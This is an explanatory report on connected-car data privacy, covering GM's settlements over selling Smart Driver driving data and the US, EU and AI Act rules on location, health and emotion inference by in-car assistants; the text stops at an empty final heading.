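GM launched Smart Driver in 2015 as an OnStar feature meant to help people drive more safely. According to Oregon's complaint, as described in *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026), the feature logged how sharply people braked, accelerated and cornered, when they drove very fast or late at night, whether they wore seat belts, and the times of their trips. Oregon alleges that GM began selling OnStar and Smart Driver data to the data broker Verisk Analytics in 2015 and made a similar deal with LexisNexis Risk Solutions in 2019. Both companies turned the data into driver reports and ratings for insurers.

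GM sold brokers names, phone numbers and home addresses, along with GPS records of where OnStar subscribers drove and parked, according to Insurance Journal's *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe* (2026). The brokers could therefore identify the drivers. GM also offered an insurance discount programme that it said would share only anonymous data. The states allege that it was selling identifiable data on everyone in Smart Driver, whether or not they wanted a discount.

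From 2018, GM collected a car's precise position every three seconds from the moment the driver started it. From 2019, the data included an ID that linked it to a vehicle. GM also licensed this data to Wejo, a British connected-car data company. When Jacobs Engineering bought Wejo's assets in January 2024, it signed its own licence with GM, so another company received drivers' location data through a deal the drivers had probably never heard of.

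GM earned only about $2 per affected driver from the brokers. The states put its income from Verisk and LexisNexis at just over $20 million nationwide, and Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected.

### How drivers were enrolled without knowing it

Most people joined Smart Driver at a dealership while buying a car. One sign-up process covered both Smart Driver and OnStar, so a customer who wanted OnStar's crash assistance could also be enrolled in Smart Driver, which scored her driving. According to the Michigan attorney general's office, dealership employees often accepted the terms on customers' behalf without their knowledge (Walford, 2026, *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data*).

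*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) describes bonuses for employees who enrolled customers and a ranking of dealerships by enrolment numbers. These incentives gave employees a reason to hurry. A better-worded screen would not have helped much, because the person reading it was often not the customer.

The OnStar app showed more than 370,000 people as not enrolled in the programme when they were. Knapp (2026) reports in *New Jersey to receive $8.9 million in settlement over GM sale* that GM later removed them from the programme but did not tell them about the mistake or get their data back from the brokers and insurers.

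### The effect on insurance

In March 2024, The New York Times described one affected customer, Kenn Dahl, who leased a Chevrolet Bolt. His car insurance rose by 21% in 2022, and an insurance agent told him that his LexisNexis report was a factor. He requested the report, which ran to 258 pages and listed 640 trips that he or his wife had taken in the Bolt, with start and end times and any speeding, hard braking or sharp acceleration.

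Dahl could get the file because the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law, gives people the right to see their files at consumer reporting agencies and dispute mistakes in them. These agencies are companies that compile information about people for decisions on matters such as credit, insurance and jobs. The Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office tells drivers how to request their reports from LexisNexis and Verisk. District Attorney Nathan Hochman told LAist that the California case started when one person found location data in a report they had requested.

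The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that insurers used such reports to set prices and deny coverage. One customer complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." It is unclear how many people paid more. Some careful drivers may have paid less, and insurers defend the use of driving data by saying it can reward such drivers. But drivers who do not know they are being scored cannot change their habits or correct errors. Hard braking may also be a good reaction to a child in the road.

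GM sold data on hundreds of thousands of Californians, as it had on drivers elsewhere, but Californians' premiums did not rise. *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, attributes this to the state's insurance law, which bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. That restriction protected Californians from the main financial harm even though the state's privacy act had not stopped the sales.

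GM settled without admitting liability, so no court has tested these allegations at trial. The company said that it ended Smart Driver in 2024 and that the latest agreement reinforces privacy improvements it has already made.

### What GM has to do now

The FTC proposed its order in January 2025 and finalized it without changes a year later. California announced its settlement on 8 May 2026, and the other states announced theirs on 29 October.

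| | FTC order | California judgment | Settlement with 36 attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | None | $12.75 million | $220 million |
| Consent before collecting driving and location data | Required for 20 years, with exceptions | Required for five years, with exceptions | Required |
| Disclosure to consumer reporting agencies | Banned for five years, then allowed with consent | Banned for five years unless the driver consents | Consent required |
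| Main checks on GM | Compliance reports to the FTC | Four annual reports to state officials | Internal and external assessments; audits of dealership enrolment |

The federal order has the widest reach because it applies nationwide. For 20 years, GM must let all US consumers request a copy of their data, ask for its deletion, and switch off precise location if the car has the technology, according to the FTC. GM does not need consent to send a car's location to emergency responders. It must also list on a public web page the outside companies that receive the data. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the law it used here, but it could fine GM up to $51,744 for each breach of the order.

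Insurance and data companies objected to the five-year ban. Two trade associations argued that it would hurt consumers, limit competition between insurers that base prices on driving behaviour, and burden smaller insurers. The last point is plausible because small insurers are less able to build their own tracking apps. In letters to commenters on the proposal, the FTC (2026) replied that GM owners could still send driving data directly to their insurer through a phone app or a plug-in device. Drivers who use these methods at least know that their insurer is receiving the data.

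Another commenter wanted outside auditors to check GM and publish their results. The FTC pointed instead to the reports GM must file about its own compliance. The states' later terms require external assessments, which is partly why Washington's attorney general called them "significantly stronger" than any earlier resolution with GM. GM must also train and supervise dealership staff more closely so that staff do not enrol customers without approval.

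The settlement's central requirement is that GM get drivers' affirmative express consent before it collects or discloses their driving and location data (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison wins $7.1M from General Motors*, 2026; Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM*, Oregon announcement, 2026). GM must also collect less driving data and run a privacy programme to protect the data it holds. Texas did not join the settlement. In its own ongoing lawsuit, filed in 2024, Texas seeks up to $10,000 for each violation and an order to delete the data.

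It is debatable whether the payments will deter other carmakers. The two state settlements total $232.75 million, more than 11 times what GM reportedly earned from selling data to LexisNexis and Verisk, but less than 5% of the nearly $5 billion in deferred revenue that GM reported for OnStar and its other software in 2025. White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors* quotes an earlier warning from a California privacy official that fines "could become a cost of doing business if they're not higher". The duty to ask for consent first probably matters more than the payment, because it could reduce the amount of data available for GM to sell.

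### What the California judgment leaves out

The Napa County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2026) defines the data it protects as precise location and certain driving events: hard braking, hard acceleration, exceeding a set speed threshold, seat-belt use, late-night driving, and the time and duration of trips with such events. The definitions do not include heart rate, voice recordings or mood.

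The definition covers data that an algorithm derives from the car's readings only if the result is itself a location or a listed event. If software inferred from a week of hard braking that a driver was stressed, the definition would cover the braking records but apparently not the inference. The judgment also excludes cars used by businesses, rental companies and governments, so it does not protect someone driving a company car.

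For covered data, GM needs separate consent for each unrelated service. This would prevent GM from treating an old OnStar agreement as permission for a new assistant to study someone's routes. There are seven exceptions, three of which are relevant to assistants.

GM can use location without prior consent to answer a request that the driver makes from the car or app, such as for a quiet place to stop, but only to provide that answer. Messages that the car initiates are exempt from the consent requirement only when they concern its safe operation. A warning about a failing brake would therefore qualify, but an unprompted suggestion to stop for coffee should need consent.

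The exception for research is much looser. GM may use covered data without consent to improve or develop products, services and technology, as long as the purpose isn't marketing and GM removes identifying details before sharing the data for this purpose. On its face, that would let GM use identifiable trip data internally to develop an assistant, including data from drivers who refused every optional feature.

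The ban on disclosure to consumer reporting agencies is also weaker than it sounds in the state's announcement, because it allows disclosure with the driver's consent. The FTC's ban has no such exception during its first five years. Since the judgment does not override stricter federal rules, the FTC's version governs until January 2031.

California's most useful contribution may be a legal theory that does not depend on proving that a company lied. The attorney general's office alleged that GM kept driving and location data long after it needed them for OnStar, then sold them for a different purpose. The case was the state's first to enforce data minimisation, and it also relied on purpose limitation. The same argument could apply to a carmaker that collected sleep data for a seat massage and later used it to guess which drivers were ill.

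### California's cases against Honda and Ford

California has also acted against carmakers for making privacy rights hard to use. In March 2025 its privacy agency announced that Honda would pay $632,500. The agency found that Honda demanded up to eight pieces of personal information from people who only wanted to stop the sale of their data. Refusing cookies in Honda's cookie tool took more steps than accepting them, and the company had shared data with advertising firms without the contracts the law requires.

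The agency fined Ford roughly $375,000 in 2026 for requiring people to confirm their email addresses before it would process their opt-outs. A company has good reason to check a person's identity before giving out a copy of her trip data, but much less reason to check before it stops selling that data, because an impostor who opted her out would do little harm.

Both cases grew out of the agency's review of connected cars, which began in 2023, but they concerned websites and forms. Neither established what a carmaker may collect inside the car or what its assistant may infer. Drivers have to rely for that on a collection of laws written mostly for other products.

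### Which laws cover which data

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the FTC used against GM, prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. It can apply to all four types of data because it does not distinguish between them. A company deceives people if it misleads them about something that would affect their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. States have similar laws.

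The weakness of this approach is that the FTC usually acts after the conduct has occurred. If a carmaker openly disclosed an intrusive practice, the FTC would find it harder to allege deception and would have to argue that the practice was unfair. An unwanted inference about someone's mood may cause distress without an obvious financial loss, so "substantial harm" is harder to show than it was for drivers whose premiums rose.

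**Routes and telemetry.** The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 does very little to protect this data. It gives a car's owner or lessee control over the data in the event data recorder, a device that stores a few seconds of readings around a crash. Other people generally need consent or a court order to retrieve that data, with exceptions for purposes such as safety investigations and emergency care. The act does not govern the continuous telemetry that a car sends to its maker, which may hold months of braking records on its servers.

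California's Consumer Privacy Act treats precise location as sensitive data. Residents can tell a business to stop selling it and, in many cases, to limit its use to what the service needs. These limits usually apply only if the resident requests them, whereas Oregon requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. Oregon amended its privacy law in 2025 to cover carmakers regardless of how many customers they have in the state. Since January 2026, the state has also banned the sale of location data that can place someone within 1,750 feet, even if the person consents.

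The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a federal health privacy law, covers most doctors and hospitals, health insurers, and the companies that process data for them. It applies when a cardiologist records a patient's pulse, but normally not when the patient buys a watch that measures her pulse and links it to her car, because neither the watchmaker nor the carmaker is treating her or paying for her care.

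An FTC rule partly fills this gap by requiring many health apps to notify users of a breach, which can include sharing their data without permission. It is uncertain whether a car's comfort feature counts as a personal health record under that rule.

Washington's My Health My Data Act covers vital signs and bodily measurements, whoever collects them, and precise location that could reasonably show someone trying to get health care. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for a product or service the person requested. It needs separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorisation that expires after a year to sell it. The attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

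Illinois's biometric law, the best known in the country, requires companies to get a written release before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of the iris or face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 or $5,000, depending on how culpable the company was. Texas also regulates these identifiers, but only the state attorney general can enforce its law.

These laws apply more clearly to a car that recognises who is speaking than to one that infers how the driver feels. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Illinois's act did not cover face data that could not identify anyone. A carmaker could argue that its camera detects a frown without identifying the driver. That argument is weaker if the software compares the driver with her own stored baseline or saves the result to her account. The Illinois act's list of biometric identifiers does not include heart rate.

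A separate California law on cameras inside new cars restricts using their recordings for advertising, and selling them or storing them outside the car without consent. The law covers images and video, so it does not clearly apply to a conclusion such as "drowsy" or "angry" once the software has deleted the footage.

California's privacy act is unusual in explicitly counting inferences as personal information when a company draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, psychological trends or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data have a right to see these inferences, even when the company produced them itself from public or purchased information.

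Californians might be able to see an inference about them, such as "stressed", but not have it deleted. The act's deletion right has covered information that a business collected from the consumer, and a carmaker could argue that it generated the label itself. Newer state regulations require companies to assess the risks before using people's data to train emotion-recognition technology.

Washington's act covers health data that algorithms infer from non-health information. If a carmaker inferred that a driver was ill from stops at a clinic and tired-sounding speech, that inference would be protected even if neither input was. Of the US laws discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing the risk of combining data that reveals little on its own.

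### The 2014 principles and Ford's promise

In 2014, two carmaker trade associations published voluntary privacy principles, and GM and Ford both signed up. The Future of Privacy Forum, which called the principles "important protections", says they required companies to get opt-in consent before using data on location, biometrics or driving behaviour, such as hard braking, for marketing or sharing it with independent third parties. According to the states, GM was selling this kind of data within about a year and continued until 2024.

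The principles had some force, because regulators can treat breaking a publicly adopted rule as deception. But the associations could not fine members, and drivers could not enforce the principles as law. The allegations against GM became a scandal because journalists investigated them, not through the industry's own oversight.

In its Privacy Promise of November 2026, Ford committed not to sell driving information to data brokers or insurers. The promise is narrower than the principles but easier to check, and it is stricter on these sales, which the principles would have allowed with opt-in consent. It binds only Ford, and its commitment on sales does not mention heart rates, conversations or inferences about mood. It is also arguable whether "sell" covers sharing data for a benefit other than money.

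Gil reports that customers can refuse to share any connected-vehicle data with Ford, but they then lose internet connectivity, the BlueCruise hands-free driving system and the ability to locate the car in Ford's app. The app cannot locate a car that never sends its position, but some of the other losses may come from bundling, as on Honda's data-sharing screen. Ford says the controls have existed for years and that it wants to make them easier to understand.

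| | 2014 principles | Ford's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Most large carmakers in the US market | Ford |
| Location and driving behaviour | Opt-in for marketing and independent third parties | No sale of driving information to brokers or insurers |
| Heart rate and inferred mood | Biometrics covered, though a pulse that identifies nobody may not count | Not mentioned |
| Who can act on a breach | FTC and state attorneys general, as deception | FTC and state attorneys general, as deception |

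Ford could also withdraw or rewrite its promise. The FTC has long held that it is unfair for a company to apply a weaker policy to data it collected under a stronger one without asking people again. This gives some protection to the trip data Ford already holds, but not to data it collects after a change.

### One assistant in different states

Suppose a carmaker with no FTC order against it sells a car with an assistant that reads the driver's route history and data from her smartwatch. On three Wednesdays, her pulse is raised when she parks near a clinic. The assistant stores "stressed on Wednesdays" in her profile and starts suggesting a café on the way home. The carmaker then considers selling the profile to a data broker.

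| Data | California | Oregon | Washington | Illinois | A state with no specific privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route history | Sensitive; she can opt out of sale and often limit use | Consent to process precise location; no sale | Clinic stops probably covered, ordinary commute not covered by the health act | Not covered by the biometric act | Unfair and deceptive practices law |
| Heart rate | Personal; probably sensitive if used to assess health | Consent if it reveals a health condition | Covered, with signed authorisation for sale | Not covered by the biometric act | Unfair and deceptive practices law |
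| "Stressed on Wednesdays" | Covered as an inference; deletion uncertain | Covered as derived data; consent if it reveals a condition | Probably covered as inferred health data | Label not covered; a voiceprint behind it would be | Unfair and deceptive practices law |
| Can she sue under the privacy law? | Mostly only after a data breach | No | Yes | Yes, over biometric identifiers | Not applicable |

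In the table, the state with the strongest protection depends on the type of data. Oregon has the firmest rule on the driver's location data, because the carmaker cannot sell her precise locations even if she presses "Accept". Washington protects her pulse data much better. California gives her the clearest right to find out what the assistant has concluded about her, and it would also stop an insurer from using her driving data to raise her premium.

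An emotional label such as "stressed" is the hardest data to classify. A carmaker might argue that it describes a passing mood and has nothing to do with health. That would be difficult to maintain under Washington State's My Health My Data Act, which covers mental as well as physical health, if the assistant had inferred stress from the driver's pulse and visits to a clinic. It would be easier if the assistant had relied on hard braking and a short answer. Two drivers with the same label could therefore have different rights because of underlying data that neither can see.

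Crossing a state line can also change which privacy laws apply. Consider a driver who lives in Portland, Oregon, and works in Vancouver, Washington. Oregon's privacy law protects her as an Oregon resident. Washington's health act covers its own residents and anyone whose health data a company collects in Washington, so her pulse data may gain protection under that act when she enters the state. Carmakers are unlikely to design a different assistant for each state. A carmaker could apply the stricter rule everywhere, in which case Washington's law would affect drivers in other states, or it could switch off the watch feature for people in the stricter state.

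If her car were a Chevrolet, the FTC's order would also require consent, in every state, for the use of her location and driving behaviour. It would let her opt out of almost all data collection from the car, including data outside the order's main definition. But she would probably lose the assistant if she opted out, and she would have no equivalent right to keep it while refusing the stress label. A driver whose carmaker has not faced such an order is protected only by her state's rules and the company's promises.

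### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could remove many of these differences. The proposed Auto Data Privacy and Autonomy Act would generally require carmakers to get an owner's consent before accessing or sharing data from the car. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Congress has also repeatedly failed to pass a general privacy law, partly because members disagree over whether it should override stronger state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue.

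A requirement to get consent before collecting data would have helped the drivers whom dealership staff enrolled in Smart Driver without asking. It would do less for someone who willingly shares her route and pulse and is then surprised by what an assistant infers from them. To help her, Congress would also need to restrict new uses of data and give her a right to see and delete inferences. A national law that replaced the state laws without doing either could leave drivers in Washington and California worse off.

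## European Union and Chinese rules

If the driver whose assistant stored "stressed on Wednesdays" lived in Lyon, a single law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would cover her route, her pulse and the label. The GDPR has applied across the European Union since May 2018, and it requires a company to have a legal ground before using anyone's personal data. That closes many of the gaps in the American rules, although there is no well-known European decision on an in-car AI assistant. China has data rules specifically for cars, including a default of collecting nothing.

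### When car data are personal data

The GDPR applies only to information about an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice considered whether this includes vehicle identification numbers (VINs) in 2023 in case C-319/22, a dispute over how the truck maker Scania gave independent repairers and parts dealers access to vehicle data. The court held that a VIN is personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to an individual, but not in itself. Registration documents can provide the link because they show the VIN with the holder's name and address.

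A carmaker with the Lyon driver's account can easily make that link, so its trip log is personal data even if her name appears nowhere in it. The data may not be personal for Audi's traffic-information provider, which receives only short-lived pseudonyms. If a pseudonym stayed the same for weeks, the provider would build a trace distinctive enough to single her out, and it could no longer safely assume that the GDPR did not apply.

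### Consent to read data from the car

A company must comply with the ePrivacy Directive, the older law behind Europe's cookie banners, before it gets to the GDPR's own tests. The directive requires consent before a company reads or stores information on a user's "terminal equipment". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of the national privacy regulators, treats a connected car as terminal equipment. Its main guidance is *Guidelines 01/2020 on processing personal data in the context of connected vehicles* (2021), and its *Connected vehicles & mobility data* (2026) is a short summary for companies. According to *Data protection challenges for connected vehicles*, a commentary by the law firm DWF, every device connected to the car also counts. That would include the driver's phone and watch.

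A company does not need this consent if it reads the data only to transmit a communication, or if the data are strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. The second exception covers reading the driver's position when she asks for somewhere quiet to stop, but not keeping it for months to learn her habits, because the assistant can answer her without doing so. Unlike California's judgment against GM, the ePrivacy rule has no exception for product development.

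The EDPB also says that companies cannot bundle this consent with a contract to buy or lease a car. Someone who refuses data collection must still be able to buy the car and drive it. The board's guidelines do not bind courts, but the regulators who agreed on them also investigate and fine companies.

### Legal grounds for the route, the pulse and the label

The GDPR lists six legal grounds for using personal data. A company that runs an in-car assistant would mostly rely on consent, on necessity for a contract with the driver, or on its own "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against the driver's. The table gives a likely analysis of the Lyon example, though no court has ruled on these facts.

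| Data and use | Most plausible ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current position, to answer a request | Contract | Justifies only what the answer needs |
| Route history, to suggest regular stops | Consent | She must be able to refuse and still use navigation |
| Heart rate, to suggest a break | Explicit consent | Probably health data |
| "Stressed on Wednesdays", to personalise suggestions | Explicit consent | She must know that the assistant will make such inferences |
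| The whole profile, for sale to a data broker | Separate explicit consent | A new purpose that does not benefit her |

In case C-252/21, also decided in 2023, the Court of Justice considered Meta's practice of combining people's Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. The court held that the contract ground covers a use of data only if the company could not provide the main service without it. Personalised content does not meet this test merely because it may be useful to people. The court also rejected legitimate interests as a basis for Meta's personalised advertising without consent.

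An assistant does not need anyone's heart rate to find a car park, so a carmaker could not easily claim that its contract with the driver requires the watch data, and it would have to ask for consent. The court held that people must be free to refuse individual uses of their data that the contract does not need without giving up the whole service, although the company may, if necessary, charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version. It also indicated that Meta should ask separately about data from outside Facebook. A single "Accept" button covering the car, phone, watch and conversation would probably not meet these requirements.

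The court treated Meta's market dominance as relevant to whether consent is free. Carmakers could argue that they do not dominate their market, but someone who has already paid €40,000 for a car cannot switch to a rival as easily as before the purchase. This matters most when a software update brings the new terms.

### When an ordinary route becomes sensitive

The GDPR gives stronger protection to "special categories" of data, including data that reveal health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. A company may use them only if an exception applies, and for an assistant the realistic exception is explicit consent. A pulse reading that software uses to judge whether someone is stressed or unwell almost certainly counts as health data. A list of the places where someone parks can also reveal facts about their health, even though it does not look like health data.

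Case C-184/20 (2022) concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required people to declare their private interests, some of which an ethics commission published online. The Court of Justice held that publishing the name of a person's partner was a use of special-category data, because readers could deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. By the same reasoning, repeated stops beside a mosque or a clinic can be special-category data even if the log contains only coordinates.

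In the Meta case, the court said the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. In 2024 it held in case C-21/23 that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the customer may be buying for someone else. If a woman drives her mother to a clinic every third week and the car's system wrongly classifies her as ill, she should therefore have the same protection as a patient.

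The court also held in the Meta case that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data as one set and cannot separate them, the ban covers the entire set unless an exception applies. Adding a pulse reading to every line of a trip log could therefore bring the whole log under the ban, which gives carmakers a legal reason to keep the data streams separate.

Taken literally, these rulings could make almost every location history sensitive, since few people drive for a year without stopping near a hospital or a church. Regulators have not gone that far. The EDPB warns that location can reveal religion and sexual orientation, but treats it as a separate high-risk type of data. It remains unsettled how likely a sensitive deduction has to be before the ban applies.

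### New purposes and unnecessary data

Purpose limitation prevents a company from using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it originally stated. Under the EDPB's full guidelines, a carmaker that has collected telemetry for maintenance may not pass it to an insurer for pricing without the driver's consent. GM's sales to Verisk and LexisNexis would have been very hard to defend under that rule. The Lyon driver shared her sleep data to get break suggestions, so the rule would also stop her carmaker from using it to decide which offers to show her.

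Data minimisation limits how much data a company may collect. The EDPB wants the car or the connected phone to do the calculations wherever possible. If an insurer offers a discount for careful driving, it should receive only a final score, while the raw data stays in the car or with an independent company. The insurer must also offer an ordinary policy to people who don't want tracking. The score could still raise someone's premium, but it would not show the insurer where and when that person drives.

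The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) is stricter about data that can reveal traffic offences, such as speed combined with location, and says companies should generally process them only inside the car. Carmakers that routinely upload speed and location would have to change their systems or make the records too coarse to reveal an offence. For voice or face recognition, the EDPB requires a non-biometric alternative such as a PIN. It also wants the encrypted template to stay in the vehicle and the raw recordings never to be stored, even locally.

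A provider that helps find stolen cars may collect a car's location only after the owner has reported the theft. France's privacy regulator applied similar reasoning in July 2022, when it fined the car-rental company Ubeeqo €175,000. Ubeeqo had recorded its cars' positions every 500 metres while customers were driving. The regulator found that none of the company's stated purposes, such as managing its fleet and dealing with theft, justified such close tracking.

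### Several companies behind one answer

When companies jointly decide why and how to use personal data, the GDPR treats them as joint controllers. They must agree how to divide their duties under it, and the driver can exercise her rights against any of them. In *Fashion ID* (C-40/17), the Court of Justice held in 2019 that an online shop with a Facebook "Like" button was jointly responsible with Facebook for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook then did with the data.

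A carmaker that builds another company's assistant into its dashboard is in a similar position. The carmaker chose the assistant and benefits from it, so it would probably share responsibility for collecting the driver's request and passing it on. The AI company might be solely responsible for keeping the transcript. If it only followed the carmaker's instructions, it would be a processor, with fewer duties. Drivers rarely see the contracts between the two companies, so it is useful that they have the right to approach either joint controller.

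The companies must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of what could go wrong and how to prevent it, before starting a project that is likely to create a high risk for people. European regulators usually expect an assessment when a project shows two of their warning signs, which include sensitive data, systematic monitoring, new technology and the combining of datasets. An assistant that joined routes, heart rates and inferred stress would show all four.

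In 2022 the privacy regulator of Lower Saxony enforced this duty against Volkswagen, fining it €1.1 million over a test car that filmed surrounding traffic. Among other failings, Volkswagen had not carried out an impact assessment, and the car had no signs telling other road users about the cameras.

European drivers also have stronger rights over the label than Californians do. The GDPR's rights of access and erasure also cover personal data that a company has inferred. The Lyon driver can ask to see the label "stressed on Wednesdays". If the company relied on her consent, she can withdraw it and normally have the label deleted. She can ask for a correction too, but it would again be hard to prove that she was calm.

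### The Irish decision against Google

On 21 September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced fines totalling €403 million against Google, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. It was the largest recent European decision on location data, though it did not involve cars. The inquiry began in February 2020 after complaints from consumer groups and covered three features between 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, and 4 February 2020.

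| Feature | What it does | Findings against Google |
|---|---|---|
| Web & App Activity | Records searches, browsing and other activity on Google services, including location | Unlawful and unfair use of location data; lack of transparency; unlawful retention |
| Location History | Keeps a private map of where a person's devices have been, if the person opts in | Unlawful and unfair use of location data; lack of transparency; unlawful retention |
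| Location Accuracy | Helps an Android device find its position more precisely than with GPS alone | Failure to demonstrate lawful, fair and transparent use; lack of transparency |

The regulator said that people might not have known that Google was using their location to influence them with advertisements or infer their interests. Keeping the data longer than necessary worsened this loss of control. The regulator ordered Google to make its processing comply within six months, which would be late March 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

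Google replied that the case concerned "historical policies that have since been updated", according to Fortune's *Google fined €403 million by EU over location data privacy violations* (2026). Google says it has changed its practices significantly since 2019. The order suggests that the regulator still saw something to correct. The details were unclear because the regulator had not published its full decision when it announced the fine.

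The finding on Location History may be the most important for carmakers. People had to opt in to that feature, but the regulator still found that Google had used the data unlawfully, so an opt-in alone does not make a location record lawful in Europe. The decision also treats keeping such a record too long as a separate violation, which matters to companies that retain precise trips for years.

Google's car services could raise similar questions, because Google handles location from its built-in Maps app differently from data collected by its voice assistant, and a driver could easily misunderstand which setting controls which record. But the decision does not show that Google's current car services break the law, because it covers a period that ended six years before Gemini's wider rollout to cars and contains no findings on Android Automotive, heart rates or emotion inference.

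### Emotion recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some uses of AI separately from the GDPR. It defines an emotion recognition system as AI intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Act's definition of biometric data includes measurements of a person's body or behaviour even if they could not identify that person. The defence open to carmakers in Illinois, that a camera detecting a frown identifies nobody, is therefore much weaker in Europe, although the Forum notes that the Act's introduction leaves some doubt about this definition.

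The act treats tiredness and pain as physical states, not emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) illustrate the distinction with two examples. A car system that monitors a driver's posture, face and eyes to detect drowsiness, and then warns the driver or stops the car safely, is not an emotion recognition system. A smartwatch that uses heart rate or voice to detect whether its wearer is sad or bored is an emotion recognition system, even if only the wearer sees the result.

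By this test, the assistant in Agrawal's concept article could tell a driver that her vital signs suggest she is tired without performing emotion recognition. If it used the same pulse data to conclude that she was upset and offered calming music, it would be performing emotion recognition. Stress is harder to classify because it is partly physical. The Commission's guidance on workplaces discusses stress monitoring alongside emotion inference, so a carmaker would be unwise to assume that a stress score is exempt.

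Software that infers emotion only from written text does not use biometric data, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains. An assistant could therefore infer that a driver was unhappy from a transcript of her short answers without meeting the Act's definition of emotion recognition, though it would meet the definition if it analysed the pitch of her voice. This is a substantial gap in the rules for products built on language models.

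It is unclear whether driving behaviour counts as biometric data under the act. The law firm Freshfields lists typing patterns among the biometric data the act covers, and the way someone presses a brake pedal is arguably similar. No regulator appears to have decided whether the act covers inferring anger from braking.

### What the workplace ban means for professional drivers

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned selling or using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers singled out these settings because workers and students often cannot refuse. The main guidance is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Freshfields explains that a workplace is any setting where someone works, which clearly includes the cab of a lorry or delivery van.

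A haulage company may still use a camera to detect that a driver is falling asleep, because fatigue is not an emotion, but it may not use the camera to check whether the driver is cheerful or angry. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission reads the safety exception narrowly, so preventing crashes might not justify detecting anger. An employer must have an explicit need connected with life or health, and cannot reuse the data for anything else. General monitoring for stress or burnout does not qualify, so a well-being programme that inferred drivers' emotions from their watches would be legally risky.

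Freshfields says the Commission has confirmed that the ban also covers intentions, such as a plan to resign, but the Future of Privacy Forum considers this unclear because the ban mentions only emotions.

Company cars with a consumer assistant are a harder case. A saleswoman might spend her working day in a car whose assistant adjusts the music to her mood but sends nothing to her employer. Her employer did not buy the car to monitor emotions, but the car is still where she works. The safest course for carmakers would be to switch off emotion inference in fleet vehicles. Taxis have a similar problem, since a system meant for passengers might also pick up the driver's voice.

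### Duties for emotion inference in private cars

The ban does not protect private drivers. For them, the act relies on notice and on duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the main date for applying those duties to emotion recognition by 16 months.

| Rule | Applies from | Meaning for cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Protects professional drivers |
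| Notice of emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | Companies using it must tell the people exposed |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | Makers must manage risks, test the system and document it |
| High-risk duties for AI safety components in products | 2 August 2028 | Most do not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety laws |

The notice has to reach everyone exposed to the system, including passengers. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, another law firm's summary, gives a wearable that infers mood as an example of a system that requires notice. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company must disclose that the system is operating but does not have to explain its purpose under this rule, although it would still have to under the GDPR. Fines for breaching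 Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The duty falls on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and the act excludes people using AI for personal purposes. A carmaker that runs emotion inference on its servers is probably a deployer. If the software runs entirely in a privately owned car, the carmaker could argue that the owner is the one using it. If that argument succeeded, nobody would have to warn the passengers under this rule. That would be odd, because regulators otherwise prefer in-car processing.

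The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, though it sets no minimum accuracy score. In its draft, the Commission acknowledges "serious concerns" about the science behind emotion recognition, but the act still allows such systems to be sold for use outside workplaces and schools.

Older products may be exempt from these duties for years. Under the European Union's amended rules, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A carmaker could therefore launch an emotion-sensing assistant in November 2027 and go on installing it in new cars. Frequent software updates make the exemption less useful, since replacing the underlying language model might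 well count as a significant change.

The amended AI Act leaves EU data protection and ePrivacy law in force, so a company that has displayed the required notice still needs a legal ground under the GDPR for using the driver's pulse data. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR and other data laws was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

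### Limits on driver-monitoring data

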